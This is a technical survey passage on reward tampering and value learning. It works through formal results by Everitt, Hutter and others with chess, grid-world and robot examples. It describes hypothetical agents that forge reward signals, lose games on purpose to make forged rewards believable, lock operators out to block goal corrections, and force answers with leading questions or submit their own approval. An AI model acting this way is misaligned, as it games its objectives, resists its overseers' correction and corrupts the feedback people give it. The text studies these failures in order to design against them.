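| Overwrite the stored reward and stop playing | 1 | 0 |
| Install a reward function that always returns 1 and stop playing | 1 | 0 |
| Tape a photograph of a checkmate over the camera | 1 | 1 |

Schmidhuber may have been the first to use this device, in his Gödel machine. It removes the incentive to tamper with the stored reward or the reward function, but it doesn't help with the photograph.

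Everitt and Hutter prove in Theorem 19 of their report that any history with a reward of 1 at every step is optimal for an agent that adds up future signals, whatever the agent tampered with to get those rewards. (The Theorem 19 in the previous section comes from a different paper.) The result holds even if the designer's reward function punishes tampering, because the agent can replace that function with a more lenient one.

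Theorem 20 shows that such a history is optimal for an agent that uses its present reward function only if that function also gives 1 throughout. The history therefore can't contain any kind of tampering that the present function scores lower. But some functions give tampering the same score, and others score it higher. A function that ignores the agent's actions doesn't score tampering any differently, and is unlikely to distinguish a real image from a forged one. Under the theorem, the agent still pursues whatever its present reward function values, even if that is a delusion.

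The method also needs an agent that can predict the future separately from evaluating it. An agent like AIQI learns only how much return follows each action, so it has no predicted futures to evaluate with the present function. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to build a version for such agents.

### Tracing the paths from action to reward

Everitt and Hutter have since replaced the 2018 report with a paper on reward tampering. In the 2021 version, Everitt and colleagues draw causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect the agent's actions, the variables those actions could affect, and the reward. As before, the agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path leads from its actions through that variable to the reward it maximises.

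Two kinds of tampering appear as separate paths:

action → reward function → reward

action → input of the reward function → reward

The upper path does not exist for an agent that scores the future with its present reward function, because that function is in place before the agent's next action, and no action can change the past.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two other tiles to switch the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. An agent that uses its present reward function never does this, but these agents can still differ in how they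 treat the user.

### Does the agent protect its goal?

An agent that always plans with its current reward function will change its plans whenever that function changes. It might push rocks into the goal area and then, after its reward function is corrected, push them out again. Economists and computer scientists call such behaviour time-inconsistent. Everitt and colleagues distinguish agents that account for this inconsistency when they plan ("TI-considering") from agents that ignore it ("TI-ignoring").

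For example, suppose the chess agent wins 60% of its games and has 100 left to play. After ten games, its operators will install a reward function that also rewards draws, because they want a gentler opponent for beginners. The agent would then win only 10% of its games. It could lock the operators out, but it would have to give up five games to do so. Its present reward function counts only wins, and the table shows how many wins the agent expects.

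| Agent | Accept the update | Lock the operators out |
|---|---|---|
| TI-considering | 10 × 0.6 + 90 × 0.1 = 15 | 95 × 0.6 = 57 |
| TI-ignoring | 100 × 0.6 = 60 | 95 × 0.6 = 57 |

The TI-considering agent predicts that it will stop trying to win, so it locks the operators out. The TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will follow its present policy forever, so it has no reason to give up five games. Its figure of 60 is wrong by design. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong used the same idea in 2016 to make agents that people can safely interrupt.

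In the grid, the TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. The TI-ignoring agent passes the user on its shortest route to the rocks, accepts the correction and gathers diamonds instead. But it doesn't seek the correction, and it would have gone on gathering rocks if that route had missed the user.

These results depend on three assumptions about the reward function:

- It affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
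- It tells the agent nothing about how the world works. Otherwise, a TI-considering agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.
- It scores states of the world, and gives no credit for having one reward function or another in the future.

When all three assumptions hold, a TI-considering agent's only incentive concerning its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function, and this result requires only the first and last assumptions.

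Both designs have drawbacks. Everitt and Hutter expect the TI-considering agent to guard its reward function against hackers and to avoid damaging it while improving itself. But it will also resist its designers, even if they only want to make it TI-ignoring. The TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but won't defend itself against malicious changes. It also has no incentive to improve its own software, because it doesn't count the benefit to its future policy. If it has built other agents to help it, correcting its goal doesn't change theirs.

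Designers may choose between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents without realising it. Everitt and colleagues report that some versions of SARSA, a learning algorithm that evaluates the actions it actually takes, may be TI-considering by nature. Q-learning, which assumes that the best action will always follow, may be TI-ignoring.

The 2016 paper on self-modification by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter seems to support TI-considering agents. The rock-gathering agent foresees changes to its goal and judges them by its current goal, so it meets the paper's conditions for harmless self-modification. "Harmless" here means harmless to the agent's current goal, which is desirable only if that goal is right.

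Hibbard similarly proved that an agent with steady discounting never changes its utility function. He assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment can neither read nor write its program. As he notes, the proof isn't specific to utility functions based on a model of the world. It would also apply to a utility function that counts photographs of checkmates.

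### Faking the inputs

The incentive to tamper with the reward function's input is harder to remove. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug makes the car appear to be at its destination, so the car stops driving. The reward function is unchanged and works as its designers intended, but its input is false.

In a second version of the grid, the agent and its reward function see only four nearby tiles. Each time the agent steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in its view but not in the grid itself. Once fake diamonds fill all four places, the agent walks to the goal area and collects the maximum reward. Scoring the future with the present reward function makes no difference, because that function would count the fake diamonds too.

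An agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason to keep the view clear, because it needs to see where it is going. Giving the reward function its own camera removes that reason and strengthens the incentive to tamper.

One possible solution is to let the reward function read the agent's entire history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably performs the task, then a reward function exists that rewards the agent only for following that policy and never for fake inputs. In the grid, it would give a reward only if the agent moved one step up, then one to the right, and stopped. But a designer who can write this function already knows how to do the task and might as well program the agent to do it.

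### Rewarding what the agent believes

Everitt and colleagues' other solution develops Hibbard's idea. The reward function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as input instead of its camera images. The agent then gets no reward for a fake diamond as long as it knows that the diamond is fake.

This makes the agent's beliefs a possible target for tampering, because a reward function has to read them in a particular format. Suppose the chess agent is 90% sure that it is winning, and its model stores this as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, the model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still reads the first number as the probability of winning would reward the agent for losing.

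A TI-considering agent may therefore try to preserve its predictive model, even if training would improve it. It could also accept the new model and change the reward function to match. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its future models if its reward function is fixed and its model affects the world only through its actions.

Everitt and colleagues think that this solves the problem of fake inputs on two conditions. The reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent could aim for beliefs that the function misinterprets. The beliefs also have to represent progress on the task, and a model trained only to predict observations will represent progress only if it sometimes affects those observations. The grid meets this condition because stepping on the tile a fifth time removes all the fake diamonds and clears the view, which makes it useful for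 the agent to remember where the real diamonds are. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, the real diamonds would not affect any later observation, and the model could leave them out.

### Goals that depend on what nobody observes

People often value things that they will never observe. Vanessa Kosoy's essay *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa, though she will probably never see the result. A simple way to model such goals would be to attach a reward to each hidden state of the world.

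Kosoy shows that an agent may be unable to learn what to do in this case, even if no action has permanent consequences. In her example, two hypotheses predict the same observations but differ on which action leads to the rewarded state. The agent cannot find out by experiment which hypothesis is true, and if it does well under one, it does badly under the other. Its problem resembles that of the robot that could not tell whether the shower or the kitchen was good, except that here no signal has been corrupted.

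Alice's goal is different because someone could travel to Africa and check. Kosoy therefore treats two states as the same if no series of actions could ever reveal a difference between them, and she lets rewards depend only on states defined this way. She proves that, for every such reward function, there is an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of what the reward was when the experiment began.

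The experiment may interfere with what the agent is trying to achieve. Kosoy imagines a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box, using levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look in, but this sends the tools inside the box out of control and ruins the paperclips. To produce any, the machine has to leave the shutter closed most of the time and rely on its model.

Under this definition, a real win and a fake one are different states if the chess agent can take the photograph off its camera and look at the board, so the reward function can score them differently. But if the delusion is perfect and permanent, no later observation will distinguish the two wins, so they are the same state and must receive the same reward.

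Kosoy also considers reward functions that depend on the past history as well as the state. Such a function could account for the agent having once put up a photograph. But this class of functions is almost too flexible, because for any policy one can construct a function that makes it optimal. The reward function that gives reward only for one step up and one to the right has the same weakness.

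Death raises a further difficulty. A bodyguard robot might do best to stop a bullet with its own body. But if a dead agent receives the same blank observation for ever, all outcomes after its death count as a single state, so the robot could not value a death that saves its client above one that doesn't.

### Which utility functions can AIXI have?

As originally defined, AIXI can have only one kind of goal, which is to maximize the sum of its rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace this sum with a utility function that assigns a number to each whole history, whether or not the history includes rewards. They do this partly because AI alignment may require a utility function that users can specify.

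An optimal policy provably exists if the utility function is continuous. Continuity means that, for any tolerance, a long enough beginning of a history determines its utility to within that tolerance, so events in the very distant future make almost no difference. Discounted rewards meet this condition.

Wyeth and Hutter show what can go wrong without it by describing an agent that can press a button once for an undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the step at which it presses. Pressing one step later always gives a higher reward, with 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. But an agent that never presses gets nothing, so no policy is optimal.

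A utility function for AIXI must also handle histories that end. If the probability missing from Solomonoff's weights is interpreted as the chance of death, the designer must decide how much to value each possible life. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches the real chance of death, and suggest that it could equally represent ignorance about what comes next. The agent would then need a rule for decisions under ignorance, such as assuming the worst continuation.

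The choice can change what the agent does. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Successive rewards are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Meaning of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the lowest possible rewards | 1 | 4/3 |

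An agent that tries to avoid death prefers action 1. Under the other reading, action 2 is better, because 0 isn't a possible reward in this environment and so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter accept that ignorance doesn't require an agent to assume the worst. They prefer the worst-case rule partly because a computer can approximate the resulting values from below in more cases.

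Continuity is a weak requirement. A discounted version of Hibbard's utility function meets it, but so does the utility function of Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent, which accepts three forged images of a checkmate as a win. To get the better agent, a designer must describe a checkmate, or John Smith's health, in terms that will still fit whatever model the agent learns. A designer who can't do this might have the agent learn its utility function from reward, which makes the reward channel matter again.

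## Can an agent learn its goal from reward without faking the evidence?

A designer can program what counts as a checkmate, but nobody knows how to write a utility function for making people happy. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents, which he called value learners, that start out uncertain about their utility function and learn it from experience. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) credits him with the first formal treatment of how to make an agent act as its user intends.

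### Dewey's value learners

A value learner considers many candidate utility functions. Its designer supplies a rule that gives each candidate a probability after every possible history, and so decides what counts as evidence about the goal. The agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_u P(u \mid h)\, u(h)$$

where $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability that the action leads to the complete history $h$. The agent scores each history with the probabilities that the candidates would have at the end of it, which may differ from their present ones.

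The LessWrong post *Value learners & wireheading* explains the reason with a drone that delivers a sandwich. The customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the drone can find out which before it delivers. Suppose a delivery to the right address is worth 1 and finding out first subtracts 0.1. If the drone evaluates its plans with its present probabilities, delivering to either address is worth 0.5, so finding out first is worth 0.4. If it uses the probabilities it will have after finding out, finding out first is worth 0.9.

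The post also notes that the inner sum in Dewey's formula gives one number for each history. A value learner is therefore a utility agent whose utility function is an average, and this average could be highest for histories that contain forged evidence. Dewey noted that an agent cannot deliberately make a utility function more probable if the rule for $P(u \mid h)$ is well behaved, but the designer still has to find such a rule. For designs where people supply the evidence about utility, the post suggests a test that imagines a button that rewrites human brains. The design has a problem if pressing the button would raise the agent's expected utility.

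### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter made Dewey's idea concrete in their 2016 paper by using reward as the evidence, and called the result value reinforcement learning. The agent takes one action and receives one reward. The judge gives an inner reward, which is the true utility of the state $s$, but the agent receives only the observed reward $r$, which tampering can alter.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, describes how the world works. $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ in that state. These predictions take tampering into account, so if the sensor always reports 1 in state $s$, then $B(r = 1 \mid s) = 1$.

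The second, $C$, concerns the goal. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function. It treats every reward as honest, so the probability it gives to a reward is the total weight of the candidates that assign that value to the state:

$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r} C(u)$$

When a reward arrives, the agent discards each candidate that disagrees with it and rescales the rest. This is how AIXI treats its programs. The probability of a surviving candidate becomes

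$$C(u \mid s, r) = \frac{C(u)}{C(r \mid s)}$$

The value of an action combines both sets of beliefs:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u u(s)\, C(u \mid s, r)$$

The agent predicts which state and reward will follow, updates its beliefs about the goal accordingly, and then scores the state.

### Why this is still reward maximisation

Suppose that the agent receives a reward of 1. Every candidate that survives assigns the state a value of 1, because the agent has discarded all the others. The average over the survivors must then be 1 too. In general,

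$$\sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s) = r$$

Substituting this into the formula for value gives

$$V(a) = \sum_{s,\,r} B(s \mid a)\, B(r \mid s)\, r$$

which is the expected observed reward. The agent has a model of its goal and learns about it by Bayes' rule, yet it ranks its actions as an ordinary reward-maximiser would.

In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent can either reach a neutral position or lose the game. It considers two utility functions, and the first is the true one.

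| Candidate | Prior weight | Neutral position | Agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can also set its sensor however it likes. It has these options, among others:

| Option | Predicted reward | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 with probability 2/3, otherwise 1 | −1/3 |
| Lose, sensor always reports 1 | 1 | 1 |

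It therefore loses on purpose and forges the reward. Only $u_2$ is compatible with a reward of 1 for losing, so its weight rises from 1/3 to 1. The agent has made itself certain of a goal that it had considered unlikely, because that goal is easier to satisfy.

The equation for the average holds only if at least one candidate assigns the observed reward to the state, a condition the proof doesn't state. Otherwise $C(r \mid s)$ is zero and the updating rule divides by zero. An ordinary reward-maximiser would do just as well by forging a reward of 1 in the neutral position. The value learner would gain nothing there, because both of its candidates value that position at 0. It has to lose the game to make the forged reward believable, so in this example learning the goal leads to worse chess than maximising reward might.

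### Permitting only consistent actions

The forgery works because $B$ expects it and $C$ takes it for honest evidence, which breaks the law that an expected posterior equals the prior. Everitt and Hutter restore the law by restricting which actions the agent may take. They call an action consistency-preserving if, for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action could lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

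The constrained agent chooses the action with the highest value $V(a)$ among those that pass this test. The designer must make sure that $B$ and $C$ agree in every state where the sensor is honest, so that honest actions pass.

A lemma then shows that a permitted action cannot shift the agent's beliefs about its goal in a foreseeable direction. For any candidate $u$, the expected posterior is

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = \sum_r C(r \mid s)\, \frac{C(u)\,[u(s)=r]}{C(r \mid s)} = C(u)$$

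The bracket equals 1 if $u$ assigns $r$ to the state and 0 otherwise. It equals 1 for exactly one reward, so only $C(u)$ remains. This property resembles a principle that Armstrong (2015) called conservation of expected ethics in *Motivated Value Selection*, a paper about agents that have a motive to influence which values they acquire.

Theorem 14, the paper's main result, follows by putting the lemma into the value formula. For the constrained agent,

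$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\, u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's calculation of value. The agent values states by averaging its candidate utility functions, weighted by how likely it considered each one before acting, so it has the same protection against wireheading as a utility agent.

In the chess example, the forged reward of 1 fails the test because its probability is 1 under $B$ but only 1/3 under $C$. The neutral position is worth 0 and losing honestly is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent avoids losing.

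The agent can still learn under this constraint. If it lost honestly, it would learn its true goal, becoming certain of $u_1$ with probability 2/3 and of $u_2$ with probability 1/3. Its beliefs in the two cases, weighted by these probabilities, average to the prior.

The test needs only probabilities that the agent already computes. The designer doesn't have to list the ways of tampering with the sensor, or find out how the agent's model represents the sensor's condition, which could be very hard if the model is a neural network.

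### An error in the worked example

Everitt and Hutter say in their Example 19 that two other delusions are also consistency-preserving. One always reports 0, and the other swaps 1 and −1 while leaving 0 unchanged. This is true in the neutral position, where the honest reward is 0 and both delusions also report 0. When the agent loses, both fail the definition, as this comparison of the two beliefs shows:

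| Sensor after a loss | $B$: chance of −1, 0, 1 | $C$: chance of −1, 0, 1 | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | Yes |
| Swaps 1 and −1 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |
| Always 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |
| Always 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |

The error would matter if a designer relied on the example. Under the value formula, losing with a swapped sensor is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = +1/3. That is more than the neutral position is worth, so an agent allowed to swap the sensor would lose on purpose. The error doesn't affect Theorem 14, because the theorem covers only actions that meet the definition.

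The paper admits these delusions on the grounds that they preserve the relative likelihood of evidence for each candidate. This would be true of the swap if the candidates had equal weights, because $B$ and $C$ would then both give each reward a probability of 1/2. An agent that lost with a swapped sensor would still become certain of the wrong utility function. It would have no incentive to make the swap, but the constraint wouldn't prevent it from doing so.

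### Finding a prior that matches

The guarantee depends on $B$ and $C$ agreeing whenever the sensor is honest. A designer who already has $B$ can try to compute a matching $C$ from a few states known to be honest, for example because the agent has had no opportunity to tamper. In the chess example, one such state could be enough. If $B$ predicts a reward of −1 after an honest loss with probability 2/3, then $u_1$ must have a weight of 2/3. The neutral position would not help, since both candidates predict the same reward there.

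With more candidates, each honest state supplies one equation for each possible reward, and the designer solves these equations for the weights. Everitt and Hutter say the number of honest states needed is at least the number of candidates divided by the number of rewards. They don't know what happens if no weights satisfy the equations.

The designer could instead start with $C$ and construct $B$ from it, but would then have to specify how each state alters the judge's reward. The constraint was meant to make this knowledge of the sensor unnecessary, and a designer who had it could have the agent maximise the inner reward directly.

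Everitt and Hutter tested the constraint in a toy model with 20 states. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor settings: accurate, inverted, fixed at −3 and fixed at 3. The model had seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten utility functions, with more prior weight on the simpler ones. The agent could go directly to any state.

The ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. The constrained agent computed $C$ accurately from two honest states and then chose among the permitted actions, which led only to states with honest sensors under most settings of the model. Even inverted sensors usually failed the test because the prior was uneven, which agrees with the correction to Example 19.

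The experiment favoured the method in one respect, because the researchers had built $B$ from a prior over the same ten utility functions, so a matching $C$ was certain to exist. The results confirm that an agent can recover such a prior and that the constraint then works as the theorem predicts. They provide no evidence about an agent that learns $B$ from the real world, where the true utility function may not be among the candidates.

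Even a perfect list of candidates might not be enough. Suppose the chess agent's world model learns from a book that judges always give −1 for a loss, but $C$ still gives $u_1$ a weight of 2/3. $B$ then predicts −1 with certainty, so a loss fails the test even though the reward isn't forged. The designer has to make sure that whatever the world model learns about rewards also updates the beliefs about utility.

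### Small risks and accidents

An action fails the test if it has any chance of leading to a state where $B$ and $C$ disagree. Moving a pawn would be forbidden if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of short-circuiting the sensor. The theorem assumes that at least one action passes, but a universal agent may have no such action, because its mixture gives some weight to every computable environment, including those in which moving a pawn short-circuits the sensor.

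Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could be relaxed. A small tolerance would do little harm for a single action. If an action has a 1% chance of forging the reward, and rewards range from −1 to 1, the forgery can add at most 0.02 to the action's expected value. Tolerance is riskier for an agent that acts many times, because it could keep choosing actions just inside the limit until one gave it lasting control of the sensor.

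Another assumption is that the sensor reports the judge's reward accurately unless the agent deliberately alters it. In the 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter use this assumption to justify treating the observed reward as the judge's own. By Theorem 14, the agent has no incentive to tamper, so it leaves the sensor alone and receives the judge's actual reward. They consider the assumption natural because altering a sensor usually takes effort that the agent could spend on something else. They also expect the agent to prefer an intact signal, since altering a signal can never make it more informative.

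An accident could do permanent damage, however. Suppose the agent loses honestly, but a fault makes the sensor report 1. The agent then gives the true utility function, $u_1$, a weight of zero, which Bayes' rule can never raise, so it will try to lose every later game. An updating rule that allowed for some faulty rewards would avoid this particular failure.

The house robot's first visit to the shower shows that such accidents are plausible. A year after the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent treating reward as evidence can settle on a false reward without seeking one.

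### Goals that include the forgery

The formula in Theorem 14 still contains the candidate utility functions. Since a state includes the condition of the sensor, one candidate might value a state by the number its sensor reports. An agent with this goal would want to forge its reward as an end in itself. No reward could be evidence against this candidate, because it agrees with every number the agent receives. Its counterpart in Cohen's magic box example is the hypothesis that the reward is whatever the camera sees.

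Everitt and Hutter show that the incentive to forge reward disappears if every candidate utility function ignores the sensor. If the sensor's condition can change a state's utility by at most $\varepsilon$, forging the reward adds at most $\varepsilon$ to expected utility. They suggest building such functions by applying the same small test to every part of the agent's representation of the world and adding up the results. The sensor is a small part of the world, so it would contribute little to the sum. This assumes that the representation is laid out like the world and that people care about all parts of the world roughly equally.

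They also think goals of this kind may start with too little weight to matter. The constraint gives some further protection. If an action is certain to produce a forged reward, the constraint allows it only if $C$ also assigns that reward probability 1, so the agent would already have to be sure that a forged reward is what its designers want.

### Evidence from people

Value learners can use evidence other than reward. In inverse reinforcement learning the evidence is what a person does, and in apprenticeship learning it is what the person tells the agent to do. Everitt and Hutter fit both methods into their model by replacing the reward with the person's action or advice. $C$ then gives the probability that a person with a given utility function would take that action or give that advice.

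An agent can also fake this evidence. In an example from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, a robot that can make paperclips more easily than pencils asks its supervisor a question phrased so that the answer will almost certainly be "paperclips". The constraint would forbid the question if $C$ took the answer at face value, because $B$ would predict "paperclips" with near certainty while $C$ would still give "pencils" a substantial probability.

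The same reasoning applies to drugging people so that they are always happy with the agent. In slides for a 2016 talk, Everitt and Hutter say the agent's choice depends on whether it is already fairly certain that such states have high utility. They say the same about threats, which they expect inverse reinforcement learning to handle better.

*Value learners & wireheading* proposes a different remedy for an agent that learns from people. The agent would predict how people will update its utility function, using a model that ignores the influence of its own actions on those updates. The model would predict no benefit from pressing the button that rewrites brains, so the agent would have no reason to press it. The post compares this to doublethink, since the agent would plan with predictions it could know to be false. By contrast, Everitt and Hutter's agent predicts the effects of tampering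 correctly but is forbidden to act on them.

An agent with no incentive to forge evidence can still do harm while collecting honest evidence. The slides illustrate the constraint with an agent that thinks people are equally likely to prefer cake or death. It can bake a cake, kill a person, or kill a person and forge a reward of 1. Without the constraint, it chooses the last option and concludes that killing was right. The constraint makes baking and killing worth 0.5 each, so the agent picks one arbitrarily. It may kill someone, receive a reward of 0 and learn that people prefer cake. If its prior gave cake a probability of 0.99, baking would be worth 0.99 and killing 0.01, so the agent's behaviour before it has learned anything depends on how good its prior is.

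### From one action to many

Theorem 14 shows that the constrained agent acts as though it were maximising utility under its present beliefs. A simpler design would maximise that utility directly, without the constraint or the predicted rewards. This would work just as well if the agent acted only once, but Everitt and Hutter reject it because an agent that acts repeatedly would have a reason to avoid learning.

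Suppose the chess agent chooses ten times between the neutral position and a loss. It could lose once with an honest sensor, then keep losing if the reward was 1 and stay neutral otherwise. The value of this plan depends on which beliefs the agent uses to score it.

| Beliefs used to score the plan | Always neutral | Lose once, then follow the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Those the agent will have by then | 0 | 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × (−1) ≈ 2.67 |
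| Its present ones | 0 | −1/3 + 1/3 × 9 × (−1/3) ≈ −1.33 |

An agent that scores the future with its present beliefs treats every later loss as a mistake, even if the evidence has by then shown that losing is good. It would therefore rather avoid that evidence, and might even remove its own ability to learn. Dewey's formula avoids this problem by scoring the future with future beliefs, as does the constrained agent. The drawback is that this creates an incentive to fake the evidence for those beliefs. If the agent forged a reward of 1 for each of ten losses in a row, the unconstrained formula would value the plan at 10.

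Shortening the agent's horizon to make the calculation manageable creates another conflict between its present and future selves. In the discussion of *Value learners & wireheading*, the author compares this to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due after that. Two years later, the repayment will fall within his three-year outlook and he will start to worry about it, so he has a reason now to stop his future self from worrying. An agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead has a similar reason to modify itself or to choose moves that limit its later options.

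The 2016 paper leaves open how to extend the constraint to many actions. According to the slides, the constrained agent in the toy model usually learned the true utility function when it ran for several steps, but it sometimes stopped exploring too early, as AIXI can. Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report extends the constraint to whole policies by comparing the agent's current belief about the reward function with the belief it expects a policy to produce. They warn that sometimes no policy passes this test, for instance when the agent can already predict everything the reward predictor will learn.

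## When does Bayesian updating itself remove the motive to corrupt the data?

The value learner in the previous section kept its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about the goal, and only a constraint stopped it from exploiting differences between them. An agent that uses a single set of beliefs for both purposes has no such differences to exploit. In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter prove that corrupted data are worth nothing in themselves to this agent, even if nobody constrains its actions. The result doesn't guarantee that the agent's beliefs are correct.

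### A component that learns the reward function

The report's model includes a reward predictor, which estimates the true reward function from data that people supply. The data might be a person's actions, comparisons between outcomes, or stories about how people live. Each percept now contains an observation and some of these data. The agent scores its predicted futures with a reward function computed from the predictor. As with the present reward function two sections ago, this removes the incentive to overwrite the reward signal, but not the incentive to corrupt the data.

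Engineers usually build the predictor as a separate module so that they can combine it with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm. But the agent may learn to outwit the predictor. Everitt and Hutter add that a self-improving agent would probably increase its own intelligence without improving the predictor.

In one thought experiment, a city puts an AI system in charge of its water, traffic and public funding. The system learns what residents want from feedback they submit on a web page. While testing improvements to the page, it discovers that it can submit feedback too. It approves all of its own actions, including the act of submitting approval, and the residents' feedback has less and less influence.

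### A robot that can force an answer

A smaller example shows where the incentive comes from. A robot can make one object, A or B, for a person who wants A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Making A is worth 0.6 if the person wants A, making B is worth 1 if the person wants B, and making the wrong object is worth 0.

The robot can ask the person plainly and get a true answer. It can also force the answer "B" with a leading question that everyone answers the same way. The table compares a naive reward predictor, which treats every answer as honest, with an agent that has a joint belief about the person's wishes and the effects of its questions.

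| Plan | Naive predictor | One joint belief |
|---|---|---|
| Make A without asking | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Make B without asking | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ask plainly, then make what the person names | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Force the answer "B", then make B | 1 | 0.30 |
| Force the answer "B", then make A | 0 | 0.42 |

Asking plainly is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72 in both columns. With the naive predictor, forcing the answer "B" is worth more, because the predictor then assigns probability 1 to the person wanting B, and B is the more valuable object to make. The robot with a joint belief knows that a forced person would say "B" whichever object they wanted. The answer therefore leaves its belief at 0.7 and 0.3, and the best it can do is make A, which is worth 0.42. This is less than 0.72, so the robot asks plainly.

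A more suspicious predictor might penalise forced answers at first, but Everitt and Hutter expect that a long enough series of corrupted data would mislead many practical predictors. Suppose the predictor gives a reward of 0 for each of the first ten forced answers and 1 for each later one, while honest work yields 0.72 per step. Forcing answers then gives more total reward if the robot plans at least 36 steps ahead. A predictor that learned more slowly would take longer to mislead, but it would also respond more slowly to honest corrections.

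### Direct and indirect incentives

An agent has a direct data-corruption incentive if it prefers a data-corrupting policy because the corrupted data raise its predicted reward. If it prefers such a policy for any other reason, the incentive is indirect.

To make this precise, Everitt and Hutter let the agent choose what happens to the data separately from its ordinary action. They then compare two policies that differ only in their data. Both produce the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, whatever the true environment and reward function are. If the agent values the two policies differently, it has a direct incentive to corrupt the data.

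For example, the robot might make B regardless of the answer, and either force the answer or leave it honest. Under the naive predictor, making B is worth 1 if the robot forces the answer and 0.30 if it doesn't, so the robot has a direct incentive to force it. Under a joint belief, both options are worth 0.30.

Lecture slides by Everitt (2018), in *Block 3*, give a simpler test for whether the incentive to corrupt the data is direct. The test changes the agent's beliefs only so that they predict no corruption from the corrupting policy. If the policy then loses value, the incentive was direct.

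Example 32 in the report shows that a simple predictor can create a direct incentive. The predictor is a table of histories and their rewards. Asked about a history, it returns the reward most recently entered for it, or the average of all entries if there is none. All true rewards are below 1/2, and people enter them accurately. One policy leaves the table alone, while the other behaves identically but adds an entry at every step that gives the current history a reward of 1. With a discount factor $\gamma$, their total predicted rewards are

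$$V_{\text{honest}} < \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad V_{\text{corrupt}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, the honest policy scores less than 5 and the corrupt one scores 10. The agent plans to add the false entries because it foresees that the predictor will accept them.

### The proof for a single joint belief

The integrated Bayesian reward predictor isn't a separate component. It reads its estimate of the reward function from the same mixture $\xi$ that the agent uses to predict the world. Let $x$ be a possible future sequence of actions and observations, $d$ the data that arrive with it, and $R$ a candidate for the true reward function. Under policy $\pi$, the predictor's estimate is

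$$RP(x \mid d) = \sum_R \xi(R \mid x, d, \pi)\, R(x)$$

The policy appears in the posterior because the agent has to account for how its own actions affected the data. A robot that forgot it had asked a leading question would trust the answer too much, as the separate predictor does.

Theorem 27 states that an agent that plans with this predictor, and that anticipates the data it will receive, has no direct data-corruption incentive. The proof starts from the value of a policy:

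$$V(\pi) = \sum_{x,d} \xi(x, d \mid \pi) \sum_R \xi(R \mid x, d, \pi)\, R(x)$$

1. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the joint probability of the future, the data and the reward function, $\xi(x, d, R \mid \pi)$.
2. Since $R(x)$ doesn't depend on the data, summing over $d$ leaves $\xi(x, R \mid \pi)$.
3. The agent's policy can't change the true reward function, so this equals $\xi(R)\,\xi(x \mid R, \pi)$.

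The value is therefore

$$V(\pi) = \sum_R \xi(R) \sum_x \xi(x \mid R, \pi)\, R(x)$$

The data no longer appear, so two policies that lead to each future $x$ with the same probability under every reward function have the same value, however different their data are. This proves the result for one future step, and the same argument applies to the others.

The last formula is the expected true reward under the agent's current beliefs. Data can help only by letting the agent adapt its actions to the reward function. When the robot asks plainly, the probability that it makes B is 1 if the person wants B and 0 otherwise, which is why asking is worth 0.72.

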